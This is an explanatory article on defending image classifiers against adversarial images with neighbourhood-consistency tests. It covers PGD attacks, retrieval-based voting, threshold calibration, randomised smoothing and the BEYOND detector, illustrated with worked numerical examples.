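# Neighbourhood-consistency tests as a defence against adversarial images

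## Adversarial images and nearest-neighbour prediction

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that gives a picture a label such as "lion" or "race car". An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that the classifier returns a wrong label, although a person would see no difference that matters. Researchers demonstrated this weakness in deep networks in 2013, and it persists. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) describe it as a sharp difference between networks and people, even though networks now equal people on standard recognition tests.

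In a neighbourhood-consistency test, the defender compares the classifier's decision about a picture, the query, with the decisions for nearby inputs, and accepts that decision only if they agree. The nearby inputs may be copies of the query altered by noise, cropping or rotation (a sampled neighbourhood) or the most similar pictures in a stored reference collection (a retrieved neighbourhood).

### How large a change may be

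An attacker adds a change δ to the original picture x, represented as a list of pixel values. The altered picture, x + δ, is adversarial if the classifier mislabels it and the size of δ stays within some small budget ε. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give essentially this definition in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and note that papers differ on whether the classifier must have labelled x correctly. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a specific wrong label in advance, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do.

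A norm measures the size of a change to a picture, and two norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A colour picture has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software rescales to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 therefore lets the attacker change each value by at most 4 on the original scale, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. That is very little for one pixel, but the attacker can change every value at once, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

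The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the total change but sets no separate limit on any single value. A standard test setting is an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the CIFAR-10 dataset, whose pictures are 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values). Within that budget, the attacker could move every value by about 2.3 steps, or move one colour value by half its range and leave the rest unchanged. *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) divides the ℓ2 length of δ by that of x, so its budget of 0.06 allows a change whose length is 6% of the picture's. The numbers 0.5, 0.06 and 4/255 are therefore not directly comparable.

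Real attackers don't limit themselves to such a norm budget. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial images among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred the images without using optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets give a highly limited picture of the threat, but defend their use because a classifier that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

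### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to find δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as the reference attack. PGD needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label.

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget around x.
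2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel value the direction, up or down, that makes the loss grow.
3. Move every value a small fixed step α in that direction.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget, or the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest allowed value. Return to step 2.

In symbols, for an ℓ∞ budget and with Π for the pulling back, one round is

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ].

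Dubey and colleagues ran ten rounds, and Reznik and colleagues ran a hundred. The evidence for using PGD as a benchmark is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack, though many researchers now report AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks, alongside it or instead of it. Either can fail against an unusual defence for reasons unrelated to whether the defence is sound, so researchers call for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence and rewrites the loss to defeat it.

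Accuracy under attack is the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them. For an ordinary network it can be close to zero. In the 2019 experiments of Dubey and colleagues, PGD reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 3.8%. The best-tested remedy is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked pictures with their correct labels. The strongest of the four such networks that Reznik and colleagues used, a Swin-L, labels 79.7% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, 63.9% under 100-step PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack, both at 4/255. That is well above the average for the 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which is 73.1% clean and 46.7% under attack. The clean accuracy of those models is about 8.5 points below that of the same designs trained in the ordinary way. All these figures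 under attack are upper limits, since a better attack could only lower them.

So there is room for a defence that leaves the classifier alone and checks its answers from outside.

### From picture to vote

A network processes a picture in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and late ones to something closer to the kind of object. The numbers from a late layer form a feature vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers that represents the picture. Dubey and colleagues took 2,048 numbers from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and compressed them to 256. Pictures with similar content tend to have feature vectors that are close together. The same isn't true of their raw pixels, because shifting a photograph sideways by ten pixels changes nearly every pixel value.

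In nearest-neighbour classification, the defender computes the feature vector of every reference image once and stores it with a label. When a query arrives, the retriever, meaning the feature extractor together with a measure of distance, finds the k stored vectors closest to the query's. The query gets the most common label among them. The measure is usually Euclidean distance or cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. The two give the same ranking if all vectors have length one. Only the feature extractor needs training, and anyone with access to the store can add or remove references.

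Nearest-neighbour prediction can be accurate on a large dataset. In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) stored the ImageNet training set as feature vectors from a network called DinoV2. Copying the label of the single nearest reference gave 81.1% accuracy on clean images, and an equal vote among several gave 83.2%. Adding more neighbours did not always help, because distant ones counted as much as close ones. Weighting each neighbour's vote by 1/(2 + rank) fixed this and raised accuracy to 83.6%.

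Here is an invented case with k = 5. The query is a photograph of a golden retriever.

| Rank | Distance | Label of reference | Equal vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | Labrador | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.22 | Labrador | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.24 | golden retriever | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | golden retriever | 1 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.27 | golden retriever | 1 | 0.14 |

"Golden retriever" wins by three to two when votes count equally, but "Labrador" wins by 0.58 to 0.51 when they are weighted, so the counting rule can decide a close case. In the equal count, the vote margin (the leader's votes minus the runner-up's) is one, so an attacker can reverse the result by swapping a single golden retriever for another Labrador. If all five references were golden retrievers, the attacker would have to swap three.

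In this example the votes are labels that people assigned. Dubey and colleagues instead use the classifier's stored prediction for each reference image as its vote, so the references can include billions of unlabelled pictures from the web.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can change

An attacker's knowledge and capabilities are separate questions, as in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Four things matter when attacking a defence that consults stored images.

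The attacker submits the query and so can always change it. The attacker may also be able to read the model, which here means the classifier and the retriever, and use it to compute gradients. An attacker who could overwrite the model would have little need for adversarial images. With a copy of the reference collection, the attacker can check which references a candidate picture would retrieve before submitting it. An attacker who can write to the collection can plant, relabel or delete references without changing the query, which is called reference poisoning. NIST adds that some attackers can insert pictures but cannot choose their labels.

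Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, observe that the stored examples in a nearest-neighbour classifier do the job that weights do in a network. They therefore assume that a fully informed attacker has the examples, the value of k and the distance measure. Dubey and colleagues treat access to the defender's image collection as a matter of degree and test attackers who hold all, part or none of it.

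An attack is usually called white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the system returns, and grey-box if it falls in between. Definitions of grey-box vary. NIST applies the term to any partial knowledge. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, reserve it for an attacker who has full access while training a generator of adversarial images and works without that access afterwards. Dubey and colleagues define it as partial information without direct access to the model, but in their grey-box experiments the attacker builds the images on the defender's own network and is ignorant only of the neighbour search. A reported grey-box accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows what access the attacker had.

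Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, sort attackers by what they know about the defence: nothing, its general design, or all its parameters. Success against attackers who know nothing about a defence is weak evidence that it works. Carlini and colleagues call it a bare minimum, and allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying. A collection of several hundred million pictures is hard to replace. Dubey and colleagues admit that their scheme depends on obscurity, but argue that few attackers could assemble the same pictures.

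### Correcting a label or rejecting an input

Suppose an attacker has altered the image of the golden retriever so that the classifier returns "teapot", but the nearest-neighbour search still returns the same five dogs. In correction, the defender replaces "teapot" with the label that wins the neighbours' vote. In rejection, also called detection, the defender computes the consistency score, which is the share of neighbours that agree with the classifier, and refuses to answer if the score is below a chosen threshold. Here the score is zero, so the defender would refuse.

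The false positive rate is the share of clean images that a detector wrongly rejects. A high rate can make a detector unusable even if it otherwise looks good. One early detector that Carlini and Wagner examined caught 70% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 40%. If ten images in 10,000 were adversarial, it would catch seven of them and reject 3,996 clean ones.

Accuracy under attack also needs a different definition when a system can reject inputs. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) counts a picture as a success only if the system labels the clean version correctly, without rejecting it, and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within the perturbation budget.

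Tramèr showed that detecting adversarial images is not much easier than classifying them correctly, although researchers had turned to detection because correct classification had proved so hard. A detector that is robust to changes of up to 8/255 can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes of up to 4/255. If an attacker has altered a picture by at most 4/255 and the detector rejects it, the classifier searches everything within a further 4/255 for a picture that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original is in that region. Whatever it finds lies within 8/255 of the original, where by assumption every accepted label is right. The search is far too slow to use in practice, but the argument is useful for spotting implausible claims. A detector with 90% accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best in 2021 without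 extra training data reached about 79%. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art.

The proof in the other direction uses a neighbourhood-consistency test that checks every neighbour. The test uses a classifier that withstands changes of up to 4/255, and rejects a query if the classifier gives a different label to any picture within 4/255 of it. The resulting detector withstands changes of up to 8/255. However, it also rejects every clean picture close to a boundary between labels, so accuracy on clean pictures falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack. For the Swin-L above, that would mean a drop from 79.7% to about 62%. Practical tests check only a few neighbours, which takes less computation but gives up the guarantee.

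### The hypothesis behind the tests

Consulting a handful of neighbours seems worthwhile because of a hunch about how attacks work. PGD fits δ to one image, step by step, using the gradient at that image, and doesn't fit anything to the neighbours. It should then be harder to make a whole group of nearby images indicate the wrong label than to make the classifier mislabel one of them. Dubey and colleagues hold a geometric version of this view, in which an adversarial change pushes an image off the set of images that any physical process could produce, and the nearest real photographs lead back to that set.

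This is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it even before any experiments on the tests themselves. Every noisy or cropped copy of an adversarial image still contains most of the perturbation δ, so if δ survives noise and cropping, the copies will be misclassified too. Retrieved references don't contain δ, but they are all selected using the query's feature vector, so an attacker who moves that vector far enough can replace them all. An attack also doesn't have to be specific to one image. NIST describes universal perturbations, which are single small patterns that cause misclassification when added to most images and that carry over from one network design to another.

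Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors, each of which relied on some supposed difference between adversarial and natural images, and defeated every one by writing a loss function aimed at it. Neighbourhood tests may be vulnerable to the same approach. Their value as a defence depends on whether an attacker needs a noticeably larger δ to move the whole group than to change a single label.

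## How a neighbourhood-consistency test is computed

"Neighbourhood-consistency test" describes many methods rather than one standard algorithm. The version below uses both kinds of neighbourhood. The defender retrieves references for the query, alters the query slightly, retrieves again and checks whether the answer stays the same. Here x is the query, f(x) is the classifier's label for it, k is the number of references retrieved and m is the number of altered copies.

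1. Run the classifier on x to get f(x), and the feature extractor to get the query's feature vector.
2. Find the k references whose stored vectors are nearest to it. Call this set N(x).
3. Let those references vote, and call the winning label V(x).
4. Make m copies of x, altering each slightly by noise, blurring, cropping or rotation.
5. Extract the features of each copy xⱼ, then retrieve and vote again. This gives a set N(xⱼ) and a winner V(xⱼ) for every copy.
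6. Compute the consistency score, which is the share of copies whose winner V(xⱼ) equals f(x).
7. Accept f(x) if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise reject the query, or replace f(x) with the label that won most often.

The defender has to choose the strength of the alteration in step 4. If it is too weak, nearly every query passes, and if it is too strong, clean pictures fail as well.

### How much of this published systems do

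Most published systems carry out about half of the procedure. Some alter the query but use no references. The SAFER method in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) classifies the query and several altered copies, and treats agreement among them as a sign that the prediction is reliable. It passes every copy through at least one smoothing or frequency filter to weaken the fine-grained patterns that attacks leave. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also compares the query with altered copies of itself, using 50 of them.

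Other systems retrieve references but never alter the query. Dubey and colleagues stop after step 3 and return the vote. In *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025), the collection holds adversarial patches, which are patterns that an attacker pastes over part of a picture. A close match between a region of the query and one of these references is therefore evidence of an attack instead of evidence against one.

A few systems combine the two halves, but without a second vote. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) adds random noise to many copies of the query, averages the copies' feature vectors, and looks up the reference nearest to the average. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) averages in the same way but compares the result with one prototype per label, the mean feature vector of that label's examples. Both average before the search,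 so the defender never sees whether individual copies would have retrieved different references.

*Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (Xiao, Wang and Gao, 2023) describes the closest match to the full procedure, a detector for image search engines. A network turns each picture into a short binary code, and the search engine returns the pictures whose codes differ from the query's in the fewest bits. The detector rejects a query if its code is unusually far from the k nearest codes, if the network's raw outputs are unusually close to exact binary values, or if blurring the query changes the outputs too much. It runs a retrieval for both the query and its blurred copy, but it compares the network's outputs for those two images and takes no vote on the retrieved pictures. An attacker who knew all three checks could lower the detection rate to about 40%,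 although only about 45% of such attempts then produced a working adversarial image.

No published system seems to run the whole loop, with a second retrieval and a second vote, although a limited literature search could have missed one. The full procedure therefore has no measured accuracy, and the evidence for it has to come from tests of its parts.

### Three measures of consistency

Consistency can mean that the retrieved set stays the same, that its vote stays the same, or that the vote agrees with the classifier. An image can meet one of these conditions and fail another, so each needs its own formula. Below, Σ sums over the m copies, |A| is the number of items in a set A, and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if false.

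Set overlap = (1/m) Σ |N(x) ∩ N(xⱼ)| / k

Vote stability = (1/m) Σ 1[V(xⱼ) = V(x)]

Consistency score = (1/m) Σ 1[V(xⱼ) = f(x)]

Set overlap can be low even when the image has not been attacked. In a collection of a billion photographs, a slight crop may replace all five reference photographs of golden retrievers with five different ones without changing the vote. The new references only need to show the same kind of thing, and whether they do depends on the feature extractor. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) includes example searches in which the query had been adversarially changed by 4/255. A search system built on a robust network still returned pictures with the right content, but DreamSim and LipSim did not.

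An overlap of 1 guarantees a stable vote only if all votes count equally. If votes are weighted by rank, two references can swap ranks within the set and reverse a close result.

Vote stability and the consistency score are identical whenever the vote on the unaltered query agrees with the classifier. They differ if an attacker has fooled the classifier but not the retriever, as with the dog labelled "teapot" earlier. If all altered copies of that image also retrieve dogs, vote stability is 1 and the consistency score is 0, so a defender who measured only stability would miss the attack.

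### Setting the threshold

A defender can set the threshold without having seen any attack, by running the test on clean images and choosing a threshold that few of them fail. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact rule for this. The paper's own detector looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, but the rule works for any score that is higher for more suspicious images, such as 1 minus the consistency score.

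Take n clean pictures that played no part in building the test, and sort their suspicion scores from lowest to highest. For a false positive rate of α, the threshold is the score at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The defender rejects any later query that scores above it. With 999 clean pictures and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th score. With fewer than 19 pictures the formula points past the end of the list, so the defender cannot reject anything at that rate.

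If later clean pictures are statistically similar to the calibration pictures, the chance of rejecting one is at most α. This chance is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn, so a particular set can give a slightly higher rate. When Yun and colleagues calibrated their detector on 5,000 pictures for a target rate of 5%, it rejected 5.58% of another 5,000. The guarantee no longer holds if the pictures change, for instance when users switch to a different camera. Under severe shifts, the old threshold rejected too many clean pictures, and recalibrating on pictures of the new kind brought the rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36% in five cases.

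With ten copies, the consistency score can take only eleven values, so the defender may be unable to set a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. Suppose 3% of clean pictures score 0.6 or less and 9% score 0.7 or less. The rule then rejects only scores of 0.6 or less, and the actual rate is 3%. False positives also accumulate when a system rejects a picture that fails any of several checks, as the detector of Xiao and colleagues does. Three checks set separately at 5% could reject up to 15% of clean pictures, so the defender has to calibrate the combined decision.

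The threshold limits false alarms only. It gives no indication of how many adversarial images will score above it.

### What the extra retrievals cost

With m altered copies, the defender runs the feature extractor and the search m + 1 times for each query. The stored references add no work. The search can be fast. Dubey and colleagues say that approximate search takes milliseconds on a collection of billions. Xiao and colleagues' whole detector took less than 50 milliseconds per picture, and they saved time by sending the query and its blurred copy through the network together.

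Computing time becomes a serious problem when a defender wants a proof, because a reliable average takes many noisy copies. Wu and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took about three minutes per picture on one graphics card, or just under two milliseconds per copy. On that hardware, ten copies would add less than 20 milliseconds, not counting the extra searches. Pautov and colleagues used a much smaller network and a newer card. They needed on average 0.04 seconds per picture with the number of noisy copies set to 1,000, and 4.7 seconds with it set to 100,000.

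### When the vote cannot change

The defender can sometimes tell from the first retrieval alone that no slight alteration will change the result. Let d(1) be the distance from the query to its nearest reference, d(2) the distance to the next, and so on. The retrieved set consists of references 1 to k, and reference k + 1 is the nearest one outside it.

Suppose an alteration moves the query's feature vector by at most ρ. By the triangle inequality, the distance to any reference then changes by at most ρ. Every reference in the set is now at most d(k) + ρ away, and every reference outside it is at least d(k+1) − ρ away. No reference can enter or leave if the first of these numbers is smaller than the second, which means

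d(k+1) − d(k) > 2ρ.

The factor of 2 cannot be lowered in general. For example, if the query is at 0 on a line, the selected reference at −1 and the nearest outsider at 1.1, the gap is 0.1. Moving the query 0.05 to the right makes it equally distant from both, and moving it any further right makes the outsider nearer.

*PAGR* (2026), a paper on retrieval for language models, proves the same condition for any retrieval score that an alteration changes by at most a fixed amount. The condition is stricter if the references can move as well as the query. Sumiya (2026) proves in *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* that the movement must then stay below a quarter of the gap. For cosine similarity between vectors of length one, a lemma in *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) shows that turning the query vector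 through an angle θ changes each similarity by at most 2 sin(θ/2). A turn of 5 degrees changes each similarity by at most 0.087, so the set of neighbours stays the same if the similarities of references k and k + 1 differ by more than 0.174.

In practice the gap is often tiny. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana, 2025) defines the robustness of a retrieval as the largest change to the query that leaves its k neighbours the same, and notes that two references at nearly equal distances can make this almost zero. Sumiya measured the gap for 1,755 neighbourhoods of five in a fluid simulation with only 585 points at each moment, and the smallest was about four millionths of a unit in standardised coordinates. A collection of billions of references will usually have many at almost the same distance as the kth. High dimension can make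 this worse. According to a criterion in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025), search becomes unstable if the nearest and farthest distances become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows.

Fortunately the defender cares about the vote, which can survive some changes to the set. A reference at distance d(i) can drop out only if an outsider can get at least as close, so only if d(i) + ρ ≥ d(k+1) − ρ. The references at risk are therefore those in the set with

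d(i) ≥ d(k+1) − 2ρ.

Let t be the number of them. In the worst case all t carry the leading label, and their replacements all vote for the runner-up. The leader loses t votes and the runner-up gains t, so the vote margin shrinks by 2t. The leading label is certain to survive if

vote margin > 2t.

A defender who looks up the labels near the edge of the set can get a tighter bound. Outsiders can enter only if they lie within d(k) + 2ρ. Suppose *a* of the references at risk carry the leading label and *b* of the possible entrants carry a given rival label. The leader then stays ahead of that rival if its lead exceeds *a* + *b*, which can be much less than 2t, for example when most of the possible entrants are also golden retrievers. All these conditions assume equal votes and an exact search. An approximate search may miss a near reference for one copy and find it for another.

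### Three invented queries

This example uses invented numbers: k = 5, ten altered copies, alterations that move the features by at most ρ = 0.02, and a consistency-score threshold of 0.7. The three queries all show a golden retriever. One is clean, and an attacker has altered the other two so that the classifier returns "teapot".

| | Clean | Adversarial, near a boundary | Adversarial, deep among teapots |
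|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label | golden retriever | teapot | teapot |
| Distances d(1) to d(5) | 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23, 0.27 | 0.40, 0.43, 0.44, 0.44, 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16, 0.17, 0.18, 0.19 |
| Distance d(6) | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Votes | 4 golden retriever, 1 Labrador | 3 teapot, 2 golden retriever | 5 teapot |
| References at risk, t | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Vote margin against 2t | 3 > 2 | 1 < 8 | 5 > 0 |
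| Set overlap | 0.94 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vote stability | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Consistency score | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Decision | accept, correctly | reject, correctly | accept, wrongly |

For the clean query, the gap is 0.30 − 0.27 = 0.03, which is less than 2ρ = 0.04, so the set of neighbours may change. Only the reference at 0.27 can drop out, because the others are closer than 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. Even if a Labrador replaces it, golden retrievers still win the vote three to two. In the invented run, three of the ten copies lost that reference, so the overlap is 0.94.

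The second query is about equally far from the teapots and the dogs. Four of its five references are at risk and the margin is a single vote, so the result is not guaranteed. For six of the ten copies, most of the retrieved images were golden retrievers. The defender rejects the query, or corrects its label if the system allows that.

The third query lies in the middle of the teapots. No alteration of this size can change its retrieved set, which is even steadier than the clean query's. The vote therefore stays "teapot", which is also the classifier's label. Relabelling the query by the votes for its altered copies would not help, since those are all "teapot" too.

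Targeted attacks pull a picture towards a chosen category, while untargeted ones only push it away from its correct neighbours. Targeted attacks take more gradient steps and carry the picture deeper into the wrong region, where denoising has less effect. Xiao and colleagues compared the two kinds using a detector that checks each picture against a median-smoothed copy. At a 5% false positive rate on CIFAR-10, it missed 13.4% of the untargeted attacks and 54.3% of the targeted ones. On ImageNet it missed 8.5% and 19.2%. Some other filters showed little or no such difference on CIFAR-10, so the size of the effect depends on the filter.

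A stable label can therefore be wrong. The third query passes because the defender moved its features by at most 0.02, while the attacker had already moved them much further. The conditions would rule out this attack only if ρ were at least as large as any change the attacker could make. The original picture would then lie within ρ of the submitted one, so a vote that cannot change within ρ would be the same for both.

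Wu and colleagues obtain a bound of this kind by averaging the features over noise. If the features have length one and the noise has standard deviation σ, changing the picture by an ℓ2 distance of r moves the averaged features by at most about 0.8 r/σ. They then apply the 2ρ condition to labels, requiring the nearest reference with a wrong label to be farther away than the nearest with the right label by more than twice this movement. A different reference may become the nearest, as long as it has the right label.

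The protection is narrow. At σ = 1, the strongest noise tested, the formula cannot certify a change with an ℓ2 length above about 1.35, even if the two distances differ by 2, the maximum possible, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on a 224 by 224 pixel picture allows an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. A proof that the attacker cannot change the vote also does not show that the original vote was right, because, as *PAGR* puts it, "a systematically biased encoder is perfectly stable".

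## Testing stability with altered copies of the input

A test on a sampled neighbourhood needs no reference collection. In its simplest form, the defender adds random noise to the query many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. Cao and Gong (2017) introduced this method in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*. They draw the copies from a hypercube centred on the query, so each pixel value changes by a random amount within a fixed limit, with all amounts equally likely.

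The idea came from a small measurement by Cao and Gong, who trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and picked one image of a zero. They made nine adversarial versions of it, one for each wrong digit, and sampled 10,000 points from a small hypercube around each version. The network labelled most of those points "0", although it mislabelled the adversarial image at the centre. The adversarial images were therefore only just across the boundary from the region the network labelled correctly.

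A larger hypercube gives more protection but makes clean images harder to classify. Cao and Gong choose the largest one that keeps the vote at least as accurate as the network alone on a set of clean images, so they don't need adversarial examples to choose the size. On clean test images, the vote matched the network's accuracy. A targeted attack by Carlini and Wagner succeeded every time against the undefended networks, but with the defence it succeeded less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10.

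That attack suits the defence because it looks for the smallest change that produces the target label, so its images end up barely past the boundary. An attacker who expected a vote would push them further past it. When Cao and Gong doubled the noise in the finished adversarial images, the success rate on MNIST rose to 64%. But this only enlarged a change made for the undefended network. An attacker who optimised against the vote itself could do at least as well with the same amount of noise, and probably better.

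### Randomised smoothing: a vote with a certificate

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave this kind of vote a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. They use Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added independently to every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the leading label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The winner of the vote cannot change if the attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of less than

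R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations.

The proof uses a worst case. If the attacker moves the query by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r too. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how fast the probabilities can change. With two labels, the leading label's probability falls most if the boundary is a plane at right angles to the attacker's move. It then falls from p_A = Φ(z) to Φ(z − r/σ), where z = Φ⁻¹(p_A), and reaches one half when r = σz. With any other boundary, it falls by no more than this. The formula gives the same distance, σz, when p_B = 1 − p_A.

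Suppose the defender makes 10,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, and the classifier labels 9,000 of them "dog". Taking p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1 gives R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. But this p_A is only an estimate, and allowing for sampling error at 99.9% confidence lowers it to about 0.89 and R to about 0.61. That is enough for the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but not for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74.

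The radius also depends on how many copies the defender can classify. If ten copies all get the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is above 0.501, and the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.0015. If all copies get the same label, the radius rises to 0.57 with 50 copies and 1.9 with 100,000.

The classifier must also recognise very noisy images, which usually means training it on them, and its accuracy falls as σ grows. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with an ℓ2 length below 0.5. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 allows changes more than ten times as long.

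### BEYOND: labels and representations together

Most later systems provide no certificate and use at most a few dozen copies. BEYOND, a detector by He and colleagues, runs a second network alongside the classifier. This network is trained by self-supervision, which means it learns without labels to produce similar features for an image and altered copies of it. The numbers below come from the version published in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

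1. Make 50 copies of the query by flipping, cropping, changing colours and converting to greyscale. A fixed random seed makes the 50 alterations the same every time.
2. Run the classifier on the query to get its label.
3. Run the second network on the query and on all 50 copies. It has two outputs. One is a label, from a single layer trained on top of the frozen network. The other is a representation, a feature vector from a separate set of three layers.
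4. Count the copies whose label from the second network matches the classifier's label for the query.
5. Count the copies whose representation is close enough to the query's, measured by cosine distance. (The published pseudocode calls this a similarity, but the comparison works only for a distance.)
6. Reject the query if either count is below its threshold.

He and colleagues set the thresholds on clean images alone, so that the detector rejects 5% of them.

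The count in step 4 is the consistency score multiplied by 50, except that a different network labels the copies. An attack on the classifier may not fool this second network, and the two networks would then disagree even if the alterations had no effect. They also disagree about some clean images. On ImageNet, the classifier labels 80.86% of clean images correctly and the second network 68.30%.

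He and colleagues tested this explanation by attacking the second network's labels too. They report the result as an AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC on CIFAR-10 was still 82.03%, compared with 50% for guessing, so a failure to carry over cannot be the whole explanation.

BEYOND did very well against attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, about 5/255, its AUC was 99.28% on CIFAR-10 and 96.26% on ImageNet. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many adversarial images at the threshold a defender uses. At a 5% false positive rate and a budget of 8/255, BEYOND detected 82.80% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 and 89.80% on ImageNet, but only 61.05% of the ImageNet images made by a simple one-step attack.

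### Do the attacker's two goals conflict?

An attacker who knows about BEYOND has to pass both counts. He et al. argue that these two goals conflict. The change δ must be large enough to survive cropping and recolouring if the copies are to get the wrong label, but they argue that it must be small to keep the representations close together. Both outputs depend on the same underlying network, so the gradients for the two goals partly cancel and the attack makes little progress.

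The second half of this argument has a gap. The detector compares the attacked image with copies of that same attacked image, never with the original. Write g for the representation and W for one of the alterations, treated as linear. He and colleagues already assume that g(Wx) is close to g(x) and that first-order approximations hold. Under those assumptions, the difference that the detector measures is roughly

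g(x + δ) − g(W(x + δ)) ≈ ∇g(x) · (δ − Wδ).

This can be zero for a large δ if δ and its altered version Wδ affect the representation equally. The attacker therefore needs a δ that the alterations do not weaken, which would also help to keep the copies' labels wrong. The formal justification of BEYOND assumes that altering an image weakens δ. That assumption is reasonable for an attack made without knowledge of the detector, but an adaptive attacker can choose δ to violate it.

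The experiments partly support the claim of a conflict. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, an attack on either check alone evaded that check, while an attack on both together was less successful. The two gradients conflicted less often as the budget grew. Above 16/255, the adaptive attack broke the detector completely.

He and colleagues also used Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to defeat detectors. Its orthogonal version tries to advance one goal without setting back the other, and its selection version works on one goal at a time. The table gives the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that the system rejected or labelled correctly, at a 5% false positive rate.

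| ℓ∞ budget | Version of the attack | BEYOND with an ordinary classifier | BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (about 2.5/255) | orthogonal | 88.38% | 96.30% |
| 0.01 | selection | 79.63% | 95.80% |
| 8/255 | orthogonal | 13.80% | 94.50% |
| 8/255 | selection | 8.04% | 91.50% |

With an ordinary classifier, BEYOND works against small changes but mostly fails at 8/255. Four other detectors did worse in the orthogonal test, all falling to 0% at 8/255 with the same false positive rate.

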